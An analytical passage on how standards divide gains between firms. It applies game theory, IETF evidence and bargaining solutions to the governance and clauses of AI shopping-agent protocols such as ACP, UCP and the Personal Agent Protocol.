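Sometimes one side gains from a mismatch. In 1986, at the request of Japanese ski makers, a Japanese safety body adopted a design standard that no foreign manufacturer met, ostensibly because Japanese snow was different. So the two-scheme game's assumption that both firms get 0 from a mismatch will not fit every market.

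Trying to avoid a lopsided split can also waste some of the surplus, even when it doesn't cause a mismatch. Urpelainen gives the example of an asset worth 1 to a state that owns all of it but only 1/4 to a state that owns half. Dividing it equally gives each state 1/4, while a fair coin flip for the whole asset gives each 1/2 on average. Standards often have this problem because two national designs may be too different for any simple blend to work.

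We can compare the two harms by dividing the difference between a party's best and worst matching outcomes by the difference between its best matching outcome and a mismatch. This gives the share of the party's stake that depends on which scheme wins. In the two-scheme game, the share is (4 − 2)/4 for A and (2 − 1)/2 for B, or one half for each. In the game with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), if a mismatch gives both players 0, the share is 14/15 for the first player and 1/11 for the second.

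Those who think that sharing a standard matters far more than its content in effect claim that this fraction is usually small. The philosopher David Lewis, whose *Convention* (1969) is the classic account of the subject, built the idea into a definition. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* explains that Lewis counted a situation as a coordination problem only if "coincidence of interest predominates". His definition leaves open how many real standards meet it. The political scientist Duncan Snidal, whom Fearon quotes, made the empirical claim that the overall stability of coordination would usually matter more than who gets what, though he accepted that states with a long future together might care more about the division.

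The sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli reached a similar conclusion in 1999 for a different reason. They saw international standard-setting as a scientific search for the best technical solution, which leaves no conflict over distribution.

Büthe and Mattli have some of the best evidence on this. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed standards managers and experts at firms in five industries in the United States and four European countries, and received 1,385 responses. Of the European firms, 93% agreed that standards should be developed "first and foremost at the international level", compared with 52% of the American firms. American firms were also more likely to report that first drafts of international standards differed from their current practice.

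This is hard to explain if firms don't care about the content of standards, or if experts simply find the best design. The survey results are also hard to explain by national power alone, since the United States and Europe are about equally powerful in this area. However, the survey measured opinions about where firms want standards to be made, not how much money the content of any particular standard shifts between parties.

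The survey also partly supports Snidal. Although many American firms disliked the shift to international standards, 87% expected it to continue. Büthe and Mattli note that these firms effectively have to comply if they want access to fast-growing markets such as India and Brazil. The American firms are in the same position as firm B under scheme 1.

Whether a scheme's content or how it shares the gains matters more can change over time. Krasner found that before the 1970s, allocating the radio spectrum caused little conflict, and states mainly wanted to avoid outcomes that were bad for all of them. New technologies then changed the states' relative power and interests, and allocating the spectrum became a dispute over distribution.

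The case for agreeing on any standard at all is also much stronger for message formats than for rules that divide a surplus. Changing a country's plugs is expensive, but once the work is finished, the shape of the plug favours nobody. The same is true of a message format, whereas a cooperation scheme that gives one party four fifths of the surplus does so in every deal.

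## How standard-setters and early movers tilt the split

A developer can get a larger share of the surplus in three ways. It can commit first, by showing that its agents will use one scheme whatever anyone else does. It can write the scheme, including the defaults that apply when nobody chooses otherwise. It can control who takes part, for example by deciding which companies to admit and who votes on changes. One company may have all three advantages, but they work at different times. A first commitment limits how the others can respond. Drafting matters even if everyone adopts the scheme on the same day, and control over entry can still matter years later.

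### Committing first

In the two-scheme game, suppose firm A shows that its agent will only run scheme 1. Firm B can then get 1 from scheme 1 or 0 from scheme 2, so it adopts scheme 1 and A gets 4. If B had committed to scheme 2 first, A would have adopted it and each firm would have got 2. Moving first rather than second is therefore worth 2 to A and 1 to B. If each firm commits to its preferred scheme before hearing of the other's commitment, the schemes don't match and both get 0.

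Thomas Schelling illustrated this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) with a house that is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $15,000 to everyone else, so any price in between would suit both sides. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, or forfeit $5,000. He would now lose money by buying at any higher price. The seller can see this and does best to accept $16,000, so the buyer never has to pay the forfeit.

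Firm A could do the same by posting a bond of more than 2 per meeting, which it forfeits whenever its agent uses scheme 2. A would then prefer even a mismatch to scheme 2, so B could not expect A to give in. In a program game, A may not need a bond, because B can read A's program. But in the standard version the players submit their programs at the same time, so A moves first only if, before B submits, it publishes its program and gives up the chance to change it.

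When both firms can commit, each must decide whether to do so. Suppose a firm that waits will go along with the other's commitment, and that if both wait, they choose a scheme with a fair shared coin.

| | B commits to scheme 2 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to scheme 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| A waits | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each firm wants to commit if the other waits, and to wait if the other commits. Let p be the probability that B commits. A does better by committing if

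4(1 − p) > 2p + 3(1 − p),

which is true when p is below 1/3. The same calculation for B gives the same threshold. In one equilibrium, each firm commits a third of the time. They then collide in one meeting out of nine and average 8/3 and 4/3, which for each firm is a ninth less than the coin flip alone would have given it. In the other two equilibria, one firm always commits and the other always waits. Nothing goes to waste, but the committed firm gets its favourite scheme every time.

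Daniel Kokotajlo described a more worrying version in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). An agent that first studies its rival may find that the rival has already committed, and then it can only adapt. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it studies its rival, and so before it has thought carefully about the commitment. The one-in-nine collision rate depends on both firms estimating p correctly. If each wrongly expects the other to wait, they collide every time.

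### How the other side can respond

If B refuses to go along, it loses 1 and A loses 4. B gains nothing by refusing in a single meeting, so A has little reason to expect a refusal unless B has also bound itself or the firms will meet again.

B can deter A from insisting on scheme 1 without refusing every time. B's program can accept scheme 1 slightly less than half the time when A's program insists on it, and otherwise let the meeting fail. A then averages slightly less than 2 from insisting, which is worse than agreeing to scheme 2. If A learns of this policy before committing, it has no reason to insist, and B gets 2. If A has already committed, the policy leaves B with about 0.5 instead of 1. B's policy is itself a commitment that B has to announce before A acts, so the two are still racing to commit first.

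A commitment also fails if the other side does not learn of it in time. If B submits a program that ignores A's code and always uses scheme 2, A gains nothing by committing, and its best reply is scheme 2. A program that reads its counterpart's code and adapts to it lets the counterpart gain by committing. The ability to read code makes cooperation stable, but it can also put the more flexible program at a disadvantage.

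B must also believe A's commitment. Agents are easy to update, so B may doubt that the program it reads now is the one it will deal with later. A scheme is harder for A to abandon if A's partners have built it into their own systems, which may make the commitment more convincing than anything in A's code.

### Defaults and entry fees

To isolate the value of drafting, suppose both firms have agreed to choose between the two schemes by flipping a shared weighted coin, and only the weighting remains to be set. Raising x, the chance that the coin picks scheme 1, by 0.1 increases A's average payoff per meeting by 0.2 and reduces B's by 0.1. A drafts the text and sets x slightly higher than B would like. If changing the default would take staff time worth 0.1 per meeting to B, B will accept an x up to 0.1 higher than it would like, and A can gain up to 0.2. Drafting therefore gives a small advantage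 over a company whose lawyers read every clause and a much larger one over consumers who never open the settings.

Control over who may use a scheme can be worth more than control over its text. Suppose the payoffs are in money and A decides who may join. B gains 2 under scheme 2, so it would pay A almost 2 to be let in. That would raise A's payoff from 2 to nearly 4, about what it would get from scheme 1 without a fee, so A could concede the more equal text and lose little. B's alternatives limit the fee. If a rival scheme would give B 1.5, B would pay at most 0.5 to join this one.

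### Four protocols for shopping agents

Companies have been writing standards for AI shopping agents since 2025, and all three advantages are visible in them. These standards are interoperability protocols covering message formats, sign-in and payment steps, rather than cooperation schemes like the one Tennenholtz's programs use. Neither side reads the other's source code, no agent punishes another for failing to cooperate, and the parties still set their own prices. A clause that favours its author is therefore only a possible advantage, and measuring any gain would require comparing, for example, merchants' margins and fees before and after they adopt the protocol.

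OpenAI and the payments company Stripe moved first, publishing the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) on 29 September 2025 together with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining UCP*). Google followed on 11 January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers shopping from product search to returns. According to *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026), Google developed it with the retailers Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart and with Shopify, whose software runs online shops. Google also introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which UCP can use to prove that a user authorised a payment.

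Meta and Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", on 6 October 2026. It covers how a person's own agent finds a company, signs in and acts there. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, counts ten organisations at the launch. Besides Meta and Sierra, they include Shopify, Stripe and Walmart (Neely, 2026, *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*).

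### What the first protocol gained by its lead

ACP had a head start of more than three months but gained little from it. OpenAI ended Instant Checkout in March 2026, after about five months. Lumar's *ACP*, a page that tracks the protocol's adoption, cites an estimate by the research firm Forrester that roughly 30 merchants ever went live. Walmart, an early partner, had reported that Instant Checkout converted shoppers at a third the rate of links to its own site, according to PPC Land's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe join UCP Tech Council* (2026). The specification is still used for payments. Shops can now also publish a file to show agents that they support ACP, but Lumar found no such files when it searched on 5 October 2026.

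This outcome differs from the two-scheme game because a merchant that ignored ACP did not end up with a payoff of 0. It could still sell through ordinary links, which worked better for Walmart. A first commitment puts pressure on the other side only if refusing it would leave that side worse off than accepting. OpenAI's commitment also turned out to be reversible.

ACP's partners did not commit to it exclusively either. Stripe and Meta both took seats on UCP's Tech Council in April 2026. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* lists Meta as one of the companies that built ACP, and Meta later launched its own protocol. A company that supports every protocol avoids mismatches but can no longer hold out for the one it prefers.

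The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) matches features in a way that resembles the two-scheme game. According to its documentation, the shop and the agent's platform each publish a profile of the features they support, and the shop's system activates the newest version of each shared feature that both sides have. Suppose schemes 1 and 2 were two such features. If A listed only scheme 1 and B listed both, the agents would use scheme 1. If B listed only scheme 2 instead, they would have no features in common, a case for which UCP has its own status code. Leaving a feature out of a profile is therefore an easy and visible way to commit, though it is also easy to reverse.

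### Clauses that move money or control

Under both the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and UCP, the shop normally remains the merchant of record, the legal seller that takes the payment and is responsible for the order. According to ACP's website, businesses control which products they sell, how agents present them and how orders reach the buyer. UCP's developers promise merchants "full ownership of customer relationships".

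The drafters had good reason to let the shop remain the merchant of record, because a shopping protocol is worthless without shops. They also conceded less than it first appears, since the merchant of record carries financial liability for the sale, as UCP's documentation states. ACP's website advertises the same clause to developers of AI agents as a benefit, because their users can buy things without the developer becoming the seller. The merchant keeps the customer but also bears the costs of selling, which the AI company avoids.

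Merchants' relationships with their customers may also be losing value. Neely, who advises companies on AI, argues that brand and loyalty have less influence on buyers if agents compare offers in seconds. A shop could then end up only fulfilling orders while the agent deals with the customer. This is an opinion written three days after the Personal Agent Protocol's launch, without sales data to support it. If Neely is right, merchants could lose margin even without paying anyone a fee.

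UCP's AP2 extension creates proof of what was agreed. The shop signs the exact contents and price of the basket, and once the user consents, the agent's platform returns two signed credentials. The shop checks one, which contains a digital fingerprint of the basket, and the payment processor checks the other, which authorises the payment. These checks prevent the shop or the agent from changing the deal halfway through. In their summary of the protocol, AP2's developers argue that existing payment systems create "ambiguity around transaction liability" when an agent does the buying. Signed records should help whichever side kept to the agreed terms, regardless of who wrote the protocol.

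The Personal Agent Protocol is mainly about permissions. According to its website, users sign in on the company's own page and choose whether their agent can view the account, make changes, or both. The company decides which actions to open to agents. The first draft offered only read-only and write access, according to poppy.md, with finer limits to come later. A user who wanted an agent to change one booking therefore had to grant a fairly broad permission. Neely expects most customers to accept whatever default they see, in which case the default "effectively becomes the standard".

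One privacy rule may also help agent developers. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that gives each company a different identifier for the same person, so that no company learns how that person is identified elsewhere. This protects users from companies that might pool their records, but the agent still works with all of these companies, so its developer may be the only business able to see what the person does across them. Neely warns that whoever sees sessions across many businesses can learn patterns of demand that no single business can, and use them for targeted advertising or charging customers different prices. Meta develops a personal agent, Muse, and earns most of its money from advertising.

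### Who votes on changes

According to the project's own description, OpenAI and Stripe jointly govern the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) by consensus and promise to hand it to a neutral foundation as the ecosystem matures. A consensus rule between two companies gives each a veto. More recent documentation, xpay's *ACP*, lists Meta as a third founding maintainer. The project's *ACP Principles and Mission* rules out building the specification around any one participant, but the maintainers apply its principles when there is a dispute.

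UCP's original charter, *Governance*, created a Tech Council of twelve that approves technical changes by majority vote. The two founders, Google and Shopify, had four votes each, and members from other organisations had the remaining four. Together, the founders could therefore pass any change without the others.

A Governing Council sits above the Tech Council and can veto its decisions and add or remove its members. Google and Shopify have one vote each. The third seat is for a member elected each year, but it is open in the first year and Google casts its vote as a proxy. Google therefore has two of the three votes that year, and the council decides by majority. A fuller version of the rules, UCP's *Governance*, requires every member to be present for a quorum, so Shopify could probably still block a decision by staying away. It also reserves breaking changes to the protocol, and conflicts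 over its business strategy, for the Governing Council.

On 24 April 2026, the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined its Tech Council, which now had sixteen seats. *UCP Tech Council expands*, by the operator of a service that checks shops' UCP files, lists four seats each for Google and Shopify, and one each for the five newcomers and for Etsy, Target and Wayfair. Walmart helped to develop the protocol but is not on the list.

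The founders' share of the votes thus fell from two thirds to one half. If the majority rule still applies, Google and Shopify now need one more vote to pass a change, but the other eight members can't pass one against them. The newcomers' seats are also less secure, because under the original charter the founding members of the Tech Council elect the others every six months.

Procedure can matter as much as votes. Under the fuller version of the rules, a standard change passes automatically after five business days if one maintainer supports it and nobody objects. This favors companies that pay staff to follow every proposal over a small retailer, whose objection will often come too late.

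The same rules will apply as UCP expands into new industries. *Universal Commerce Protocol*, a set of slides from autumn 2026 (Handa, 2026), lists Hilton, Marriott, Booking.com, Uber Eats and DoorDash among the companies involved. Three or more organisations can ask the Governing Council to let them form a working group for their industry, but the Tech Council, where none of these five companies had a seat in April, must approve whatever the group produces.

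UCP's website lists neither OpenAI nor Anthropic as a co-developer or endorser, although UCP can carry its messages over the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created. Amazon joined even though it blocks many outside agents from its own shop. As PPC Land points out, joining lets Amazon influence how outside agents will deal with every retailer while it keeps developing its own shopping assistant.

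Sierra and Meta lead the Personal Agent Protocol. Neely advises companies to find out who governs it, and whether they can challenge its terms, before they depend on it. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a Linux Foundation project, argues more broadly for neutral governance, so that companies compete on their products and the basic protocol layer does not become "another toll road".

### Who gets in, and who is easy to find

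An open protocol does not guarantee access to the places where people shop. Anyone can implement ACP, but a merchant that wanted to appear in ChatGPT had to apply to OpenAI. Stripe was the first payment processor to work with the protocol, and the ACP website gives a Stripe email address for AI companies that want to adopt it. Merchants also have some control, since they can decline orders from any agent.

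UCP's written rules are more open. Any agent with a public profile can approach any shop without registering first and can prove its identity with cryptographic keys from that profile. Companies can add features under their own internet domains without asking permission. But names beginning with "dev.ucp" are reserved for features the Tech Council governs, and agents must reject any such feature whose definition does not come from the ucp.dev domain. Google looks after that domain for the Governing Council.

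Google's own shopping services have stricter entry conditions. Google offers UCP checkout to selected merchants, who must apply, supply their product data through Google's Merchant Center and open a Google Pay and Wallet account. Customers pay with Google Pay. With Google's earlier checkout button, the sale took place on the merchant's site, but it now takes place on Google's pages. Google lets only "specific, approved merchants" embed their own checkout there instead.

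A shop can therefore follow UCP perfectly and still get no sales through Google. In the two-scheme game, UCP's text may be close to scheme 2 while Google decides who may use it on the most valuable sites. Google's published terms show no entry fee for merchants, but merchants would find it hard to refuse one if most of their customers came through Google.

Shopify's influence comes from the defaults it sets for its shops. *UCP Tech Council expands* reports that Shopify moved all its shops to UCP's April version within four days of its release, after which 99.4% of the shops that the author's service had verified were on the latest version. That service had counted more than 4,500 merchants building on UCP, but a caption in Rijo's September article puts adoption at 26 sites. The two figures must measure different things, and the larger one is a poor guide to how many merchants chose UCP for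 themselves. It is also a poor guide to what agents can do in those shops. Only 3 of the 4,024 shops in an April survey by the same service supported account linking, which lets an agent act for a signed-in customer.

The Personal Agent Protocol is spreading in the same way. Version 1.0 came out in November 2026 with more than 100 design partners, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Every Shopify shop automatically publishes the file that tells agents how to connect, so few merchants had to decide whether to adopt the protocol. Meta's Muse looks for that file first on every site it visits, so its users may find it harder to deal with a company that does not publish one.

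However, automatic publication does not ensure that the agents can work together. On 17 November, the post's author checked the files of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury. All four still used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for the new version could not have used any of them.

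## How a contested split delays a shared standard

One or two companies led the development of each of the shopping protocols and could publish without waiting for their rivals to agree. A standard that several developers must all accept can take much longer. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, reported in 1991 that it took 87 months on average to develop one. By 1999 it was finishing a fifth of them in under three years. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, quote these figures and argue that such delays arise partly from technical work and partly because companies hold out for the version they prefer.

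### Holding out as a war of attrition

In a war of attrition, both sides lose something by waiting, and the contest ends when one gives up. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) applies this model to standards committees, whose members all prefer either proposal to no standard but disagree about which is better.

Suppose the two firms in the two-scheme game have not yet agreed on a scheme, and treat the payoffs as yearly amounts. Both firms earn nothing until one concedes. Let W be a firm's yearly income if it wins, L its yearly income if it concedes, and r the rate at which it discounts future income. An income of L a year, starting today and continuing forever, is worth L/r.

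At every moment, a firm can concede or wait a little longer. Waiting for a short time dt costs it L × dt, the income it would have had by conceding. If the rival concedes in that time, the firm gains (W − L)/r. Let λ be the rate at which the rival concedes, so that the chance of this happening is λ × dt. The cost and the expected gain are equal when

λ(W − L)/r = L, or λ = r × L/(W − L).

The firm would always wait if its rival conceded faster than this, and would give up at once if the rival conceded more slowly. A standoff in which either side might give way at any time therefore requires both firms to concede at exactly these rates.

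For firm A, W is 4 and L is 2, so B must concede at rate r. For firm B, W is 2 and L is 1, so A must also concede at rate r. With a discount rate of 10% a year, each firm has roughly a 10% chance of conceding in each year of the standoff. The combined rate is 20% a year, so the expected delay is five years. Half of these standoffs would end within three and a half years, but about one in seven would last more than ten.

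The firms gain nothing by waiting. Each is always indifferent between waiting and conceding, so its expected payoff is what it would get by conceding on the first day, which in yearly terms is 2 for A and 1 for B. A fair coin flip on the first day would give them 3 and 1.5. The standoff also results in each scheme half the time, but the delay loses a third of the value. Farrell and Simcoe report that in the 1988 model, too, an immediate random choice beats the war of attrition when the two sides are in symmetric positions.

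The game also has equilibria with no delay. If everyone expects A to hold out forever, B does best to concede at once, and A does best to concede if everyone expects B to hold out. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that this may happen when one company is the obvious standard-setter, as IBM once was in computing and AT&T in American telecommunications. The other firm also concedes at once if its rival convincingly commits first. Five years is therefore the longest expected delay among the game's equilibria, and it applies when neither firm has reason to expect the other to give way.

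Slow committees may still be better than a market in which companies make irrevocable choices without talking to each other. When Farrell and Saloner compared the two, the committee took longer but was more likely to end with a common standard, and it did better overall even after they accounted for the value of speed. It did better still when members could also act on their own during the talks, because one member's move could end the deadlock.

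### How the gap between winning and losing affects the delay

The expected delay depends on how much more a firm earns by winning than by conceding. If that gap is the same fraction of the conceding payoff for both firms, v = (W − L)/L, each concedes at rate r/v, where r is the discount rate, and the expected delay is v/(2r). The table uses a discount rate of 10%, and its last column compares the standoff with an immediate coin flip.

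| Winner's payoff compared with loser's | Expected delay | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% more | 1 year | 9% |
| Twice as much | 5 years | 33% |
| Four times as much | 15 years | 60% |

The first row matches an example from Fearon, who calculates that the parties would agree within a year about 63% of the time. Small disagreements about the split should therefore cause only modest delays, but a scheme that gives one side several times as much as the other could hold up a standard for longer than the technology lasts.

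The discount rate changes the length of the delay but not the share of value lost. At a rate of 100% a year, the firms in the two-scheme game would settle after six months on average instead of five years, but would still lose a third of the value. Impatient firms give in sooner, but they lose more value with each month of waiting. Farrell and Simcoe prove the same result for a version of the model in which the parties have private information.

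The formula gives an odd result when only one firm's stakes change. Suppose scheme 1 paid A 6 a year instead of 4. The higher prize would make A more willing to wait, so B would have to concede at half the previous rate to keep A indifferent between waiting and conceding. A's own rate would stay the same because it depends on B's payoffs. A would therefore lose two out of three standoffs, even though it would have more to gain from winning than before.

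Few negotiators would expect this result, and it depends on both firms knowing each other's payoffs exactly. In a second version of Fearon's model, each side knows only its own loss from going without a deal. The side with the smaller loss then holds out longer and wins. The simple formula fits standoffs between well-matched rivals better than those between a large company and a small one.

### Why a lasting agreement can be harder to reach

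Scholars of international cooperation had thought that a long future together helped states reach agreement, because states that expect to keep dealing with each other have more to lose by cheating. Fearon argued that it also gives them a reason to bargain harder. In the two-scheme game, winning is worth an extra 2 a year to A. Lowering the discount rate from 10% to 5% raises the present value of that stream from 20 to 40, and the expected delay from five years to ten.

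Bargaining hard makes sense only if the parties expect the deal to hold. In Fearon's model, two states choose between two possible deals and then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each is tempted to break the chosen one. If neither deal is enforceable, the states have no reason to negotiate seriously. If only one is enforceable, they have nothing to argue about. A standoff arises when both are enforceable. Programs that read each other's code, Tennenholtz's solution to cheating, can enforce a very wide range of deals. They therefore put their developers in this third situation and give them more reason to fight over the terms.

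But the parties who cause a longer delay do not necessarily lose more from it. Firms with a discount rate of 5% wait twice as long as firms with a rate of 10%, but each year of delay matters half as much to them, so both pairs lose a third of the value. Outsiders who want the standard sooner may lose more. If the firms discount at 5% and their customers at 10%, the customers lose half of what an immediate standard would have been worth to them.

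An agreement should be easier to reach if it will last a shorter time. Fearon contrasts central banks that cooperate for a limited time to stabilise a currency with treaties that set rules for the foreseeable future. When there is less time to enjoy the gains, the parties have less reason to spend it holding out for better terms. A cooperation scheme that developers expect to replace next year is closer to the currency case.

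As evidence, Fearon cites studies in which governments struggled more over terms than over cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, found little sign that fear of broken promises had hampered the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. Fearon adds that such evidence can mislead, because governments negotiate seriously only when they expect to be able to enforce a deal. The negotiations that scholars study are therefore ones in which governments already expected enforcement to be possible.

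The model's most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are possible. In the usual bargaining models, parties who can offer any division and know each other's payoffs agree at once. Long standoffs can return when each side is unsure how much the other would accept, because a side can hold out to show that it is able to wait. Concessions can therefore shorten a dispute but may not end it.

### Internet standards from 1993 to 2003

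The best measurements of such delays come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that run the Internet. Its early members were mostly academic and government researchers. As the Internet became commercial, the share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001, and companies brought their commercial disputes with them. For example, Microsoft and AOL both submitted proposals to a group working on instant messaging while they were competing for that market.

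Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, asked whether these conflicts slowed the IETF down. In his model, each committee member sponsors a proposal. In every round, the members may improve their designs, and the one with the best design asks the others to accept it, offering concessions if necessary. Everyone must agree. Some delay is useful because the designs get better. The committee waits too long only if winning brings private benefits and members who make concessions lose more than the recipients gain. A losing member then keeps objecting, hoping its own design will be ahead in the next round.

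Simcoe measured private interests by what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of organisations on a working group's mailing list with commercial internet addresses. He also measured how long each draft took from first submission to last revision. Proposed standards took 774 days on average.

Companies might join groups whose technical problems are harder, so simply comparing commercial and academic groups would not be enough. Simcoe therefore used a control group of documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing them, such as reports of experiments and advice on using a standard. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but nobody has to comply with them, so companies have little reason to block them. They took 595 days on average. If commercial groups were slow for some general reason, such as a disorganised chair, their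 unendorsed documents should be late too.

Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time it took to produce a standard, relative to the control documents. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of 234 days, or about eight months.

Comparing documents within the same working group reduces the estimate to 5.4 days per point. Simcoe also allowed for authors turning a controversial standard into an unendorsed document to avoid a fight. He used words such as "MUST" and "SHALL" in the first draft as a sign of their original intent, and the estimate rose to 12.3 days. Over 30 points, these two estimates amount to a delay of about five months and a year. All these day counts come from the 2010 manuscript. Simcoe (2012), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, also links the slowdown to conflicts over who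 would gain from commercialisation.

Two further patterns fit this explanation. The effect was largest for standards close to the applications that people use, where companies were innovating fastest and had products to protect, and close to zero in some other areas. Standards with authors from universities and non-profit organisations also took three to six months longer, relative to the control documents. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade, since they usually work on only one or two standards and cannot offer favours in other committees. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker, because it is no longer statistically significant when he compares documents within the same group.

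### What the IETF data leave open

Companies were not randomly assigned to working groups. The control documents account for anything that slows both kinds of document, but not for problems that affect only standards. The estimate would be too high if companies were drawn to standards that were unusually hard to design, while the accompanying advice was easy to write. The ratio is also based on who was on the mailing list, not on how much money they stood to gain.

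Simcoe's model allows compromise, unlike the war of attrition, so the results also don't test the formula r × L/(W − L). We can still use the formula to judge the scale of the effect. With two equal sides and a discount rate of 10%, an expected delay of eight months would mean that winning was worth about 13% more than conceding. The gap in the two-scheme game is 100%. If the formula is roughly right, the disputes at the IETF were mild compared with those a very lopsided cooperation scheme could cause.

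We also can't tell from the data how much of the extra time was wasted. In earlier drafts, Simcoe found that standards that took longer to publish received more citations, but he found no such pattern in the control documents. The extra debate may have produced better standards, or people may have argued longer about some standards and cited them more because they were more important from the start.

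Holding out can lead to a better standard even if nobody changes a design. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, each sponsor privately knows the quality of its own proposal. A sponsor with a better proposal gains more if it is adopted, so it waits longer, and the better proposal wins. Whether this is worth the delay depends on the gap v. More waiting is worthwhile only while the expected quality of the remaining proposals is more than 1 + v times that of the next one to drop out. With v = 1, as in the two-scheme game, their expected quality must be more than twice as high.

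Sponsors may also outlast their rivals because they are large and need the standard less urgently, rather than because their proposals are better, as Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge. When both proposals are excellent, the delay is long even though one is only slightly better than the other.

### Small differences and missed meetings

Disagreement over a split can prevent people from coordinating even when they choose only once and have no chance to hold out. Thomas Schelling showed that strangers can often meet without communicating by choosing something that stands out, which he called a focal point. The web appendix to *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) describes experiments testing whether this still works when the players' interests differ slightly.

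In one of them, people imagined playing with a University of Chicago student. Each player chose either the Sears Tower, then the city's most famous skyscraper, or the much less famous AT&T Building across the street. If they chose the same building, each would get $100, and otherwise nothing. In another version, one player would get $110 at the Sears Tower and the other $110 at the AT&T Building. The money was hypothetical, but a similar game with the options X and Y paid real money, either $5 each or $5 to one player and $6 to the other.

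When payoffs were equal, the well-known building was an effective focal point. A small difference in payoffs made players fail to coordinate much more often, even though the player with the smaller prize would still have done far better by going along than by failing to match the other player's choice.

In theory, the damage can be so large because both games have an equilibrium in which the players often fail to match. In the $5 and $6 game, each player picks the option that favours them with probability 6/11, so they match slightly less than half the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random. In the corresponding equilibrium of the two-scheme game, the firms match in four meetings out of nine. They average 4/3 and 2/3, which are exactly the floors that the folk theorem guarantees them.

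Higher stakes do not seem to solve the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes in games like these. Raising them made people coordinate on the obvious label more often when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when the payoffs were unequal. In the unequal games, players coordinated about as often as the random equilibrium predicts. So developers may fail to find a common scheme even when a lot of money depends on it.

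### From committees and students to AI developers

The experiments apply most directly to developers who release their agents without consulting each other. The players in the X and Y game were anonymous, chose once and could not talk. Developers can exchange drafts for months and read each other's published code, which should prevent accidental mismatches. But IETF members also talked constantly, at meetings and on mailing lists, and their disputes still slowed them down, because companies can know what the others want and still disagree.

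The IETF is a closer comparison, because its members were companies and researchers choosing technical standards for a new industry. Two differences suggest that disputes among AI developers could last longer. An internet standard affects profits indirectly, through patents or a head start in selling products, whereas a cooperation scheme can set each side's share of every deal. There are also few leading AI developers. In Simcoe's model, conflict causes more delay in smaller committees, because each member has a better chance of winning and so more reason to hold out.

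AI changes quickly, so the delays may be shorter. If developers expect a new generation of agents to make a dispute irrelevant within a year or two, they should heavily discount the gains from winning and settle in months. They would still waste the same share of the gains, which would last for less time. But rapid change also gives them a better reason to wait, since next month's design may be an improvement. At the IETF, commercial interests caused the most delay in the areas with the fastest innovation.

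The difficulty of switching systems also affects how long a standoff lasts. Urpelainen studied talks on chemical safety at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, using documents and dozens of interviews with regulators and industry representatives. Governments agreed to accept one another's test data but failed to do the same for the notices companies must file before selling a chemical. Urpelainen attributes the difference to incompatible national systems that had become too entrenched to change easily. Agents are easy to update, so developers should find it easier to concede, which should shorten the standoff.

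A workable stopgap lengthens the delay. While the shopping protocols competed, for example, merchants could still sell through ordinary links. Suppose that during the standoff each firm in the two-scheme game could earn half of what it would get by conceding. Waiting would cost half as much, so each firm would concede at half the rate and the expected delay would double to ten years. Their expected payoffs would still be 2 and 1, because the longer delay would cancel out the stopgap's earnings.

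Developers can also avoid a long negotiation by leaving most of the industry out of it. A handful of large companies typically organise consortia such as the Bluetooth group, and Simcoe suggests that the tension between speed and control may explain why such consortia are popular. The founders of the first two shopping protocols likewise began with enough votes to make technical changes on their own. These arrangements are fast because the companies most likely to object to the split have no veto.

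## Bargaining solutions as rules for choosing a scheme

Developers who don't want to argue over every scheme could agree in advance on a formula for choosing one. Economists call such a formula a bargaining solution, and Nash (1950) proposed the first in *The Bargaining Problem*. A bargaining solution takes the payoffs the parties could reach together and what each gets without a deal, and returns a single outcome. Nash meant his as a forecast of what two fully informed and equally skilled bargainers would agree on. A bargaining solution can also serve as advice, like an arbitrator's proposal, as Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Developers writing a standard would use it as advice, since their programs will do whatever it prescribes.

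### Four rules and what they pick

Let g_A and g_B be the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Let h_A and h_B be each party's best hope, the largest gain it could get without leaving the other worse off than its fallback.

| Rule | Outcome it picks |
|---|---|
| Nash | the largest product, g_A × g_B |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the largest gains for which g_A / h_A = g_B / h_B |
| Egalitarian | the largest gains for which g_A = g_B |
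| Utilitarian | the largest total, g_A + g_B |

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed their rule in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, and Kalai analysed the egalitarian rule in 1977. Adding up payoffs is a much older idea. The economist John Harsanyi defended it in 1955 using modern utility theory.

In the two-scheme game the fallback is (0, 0), so gains are the same as payoffs. If a shared coin picks scheme 1 with probability x, firm A averages 2 + 2x and firm B averages 2 − x. The rules then give these results:

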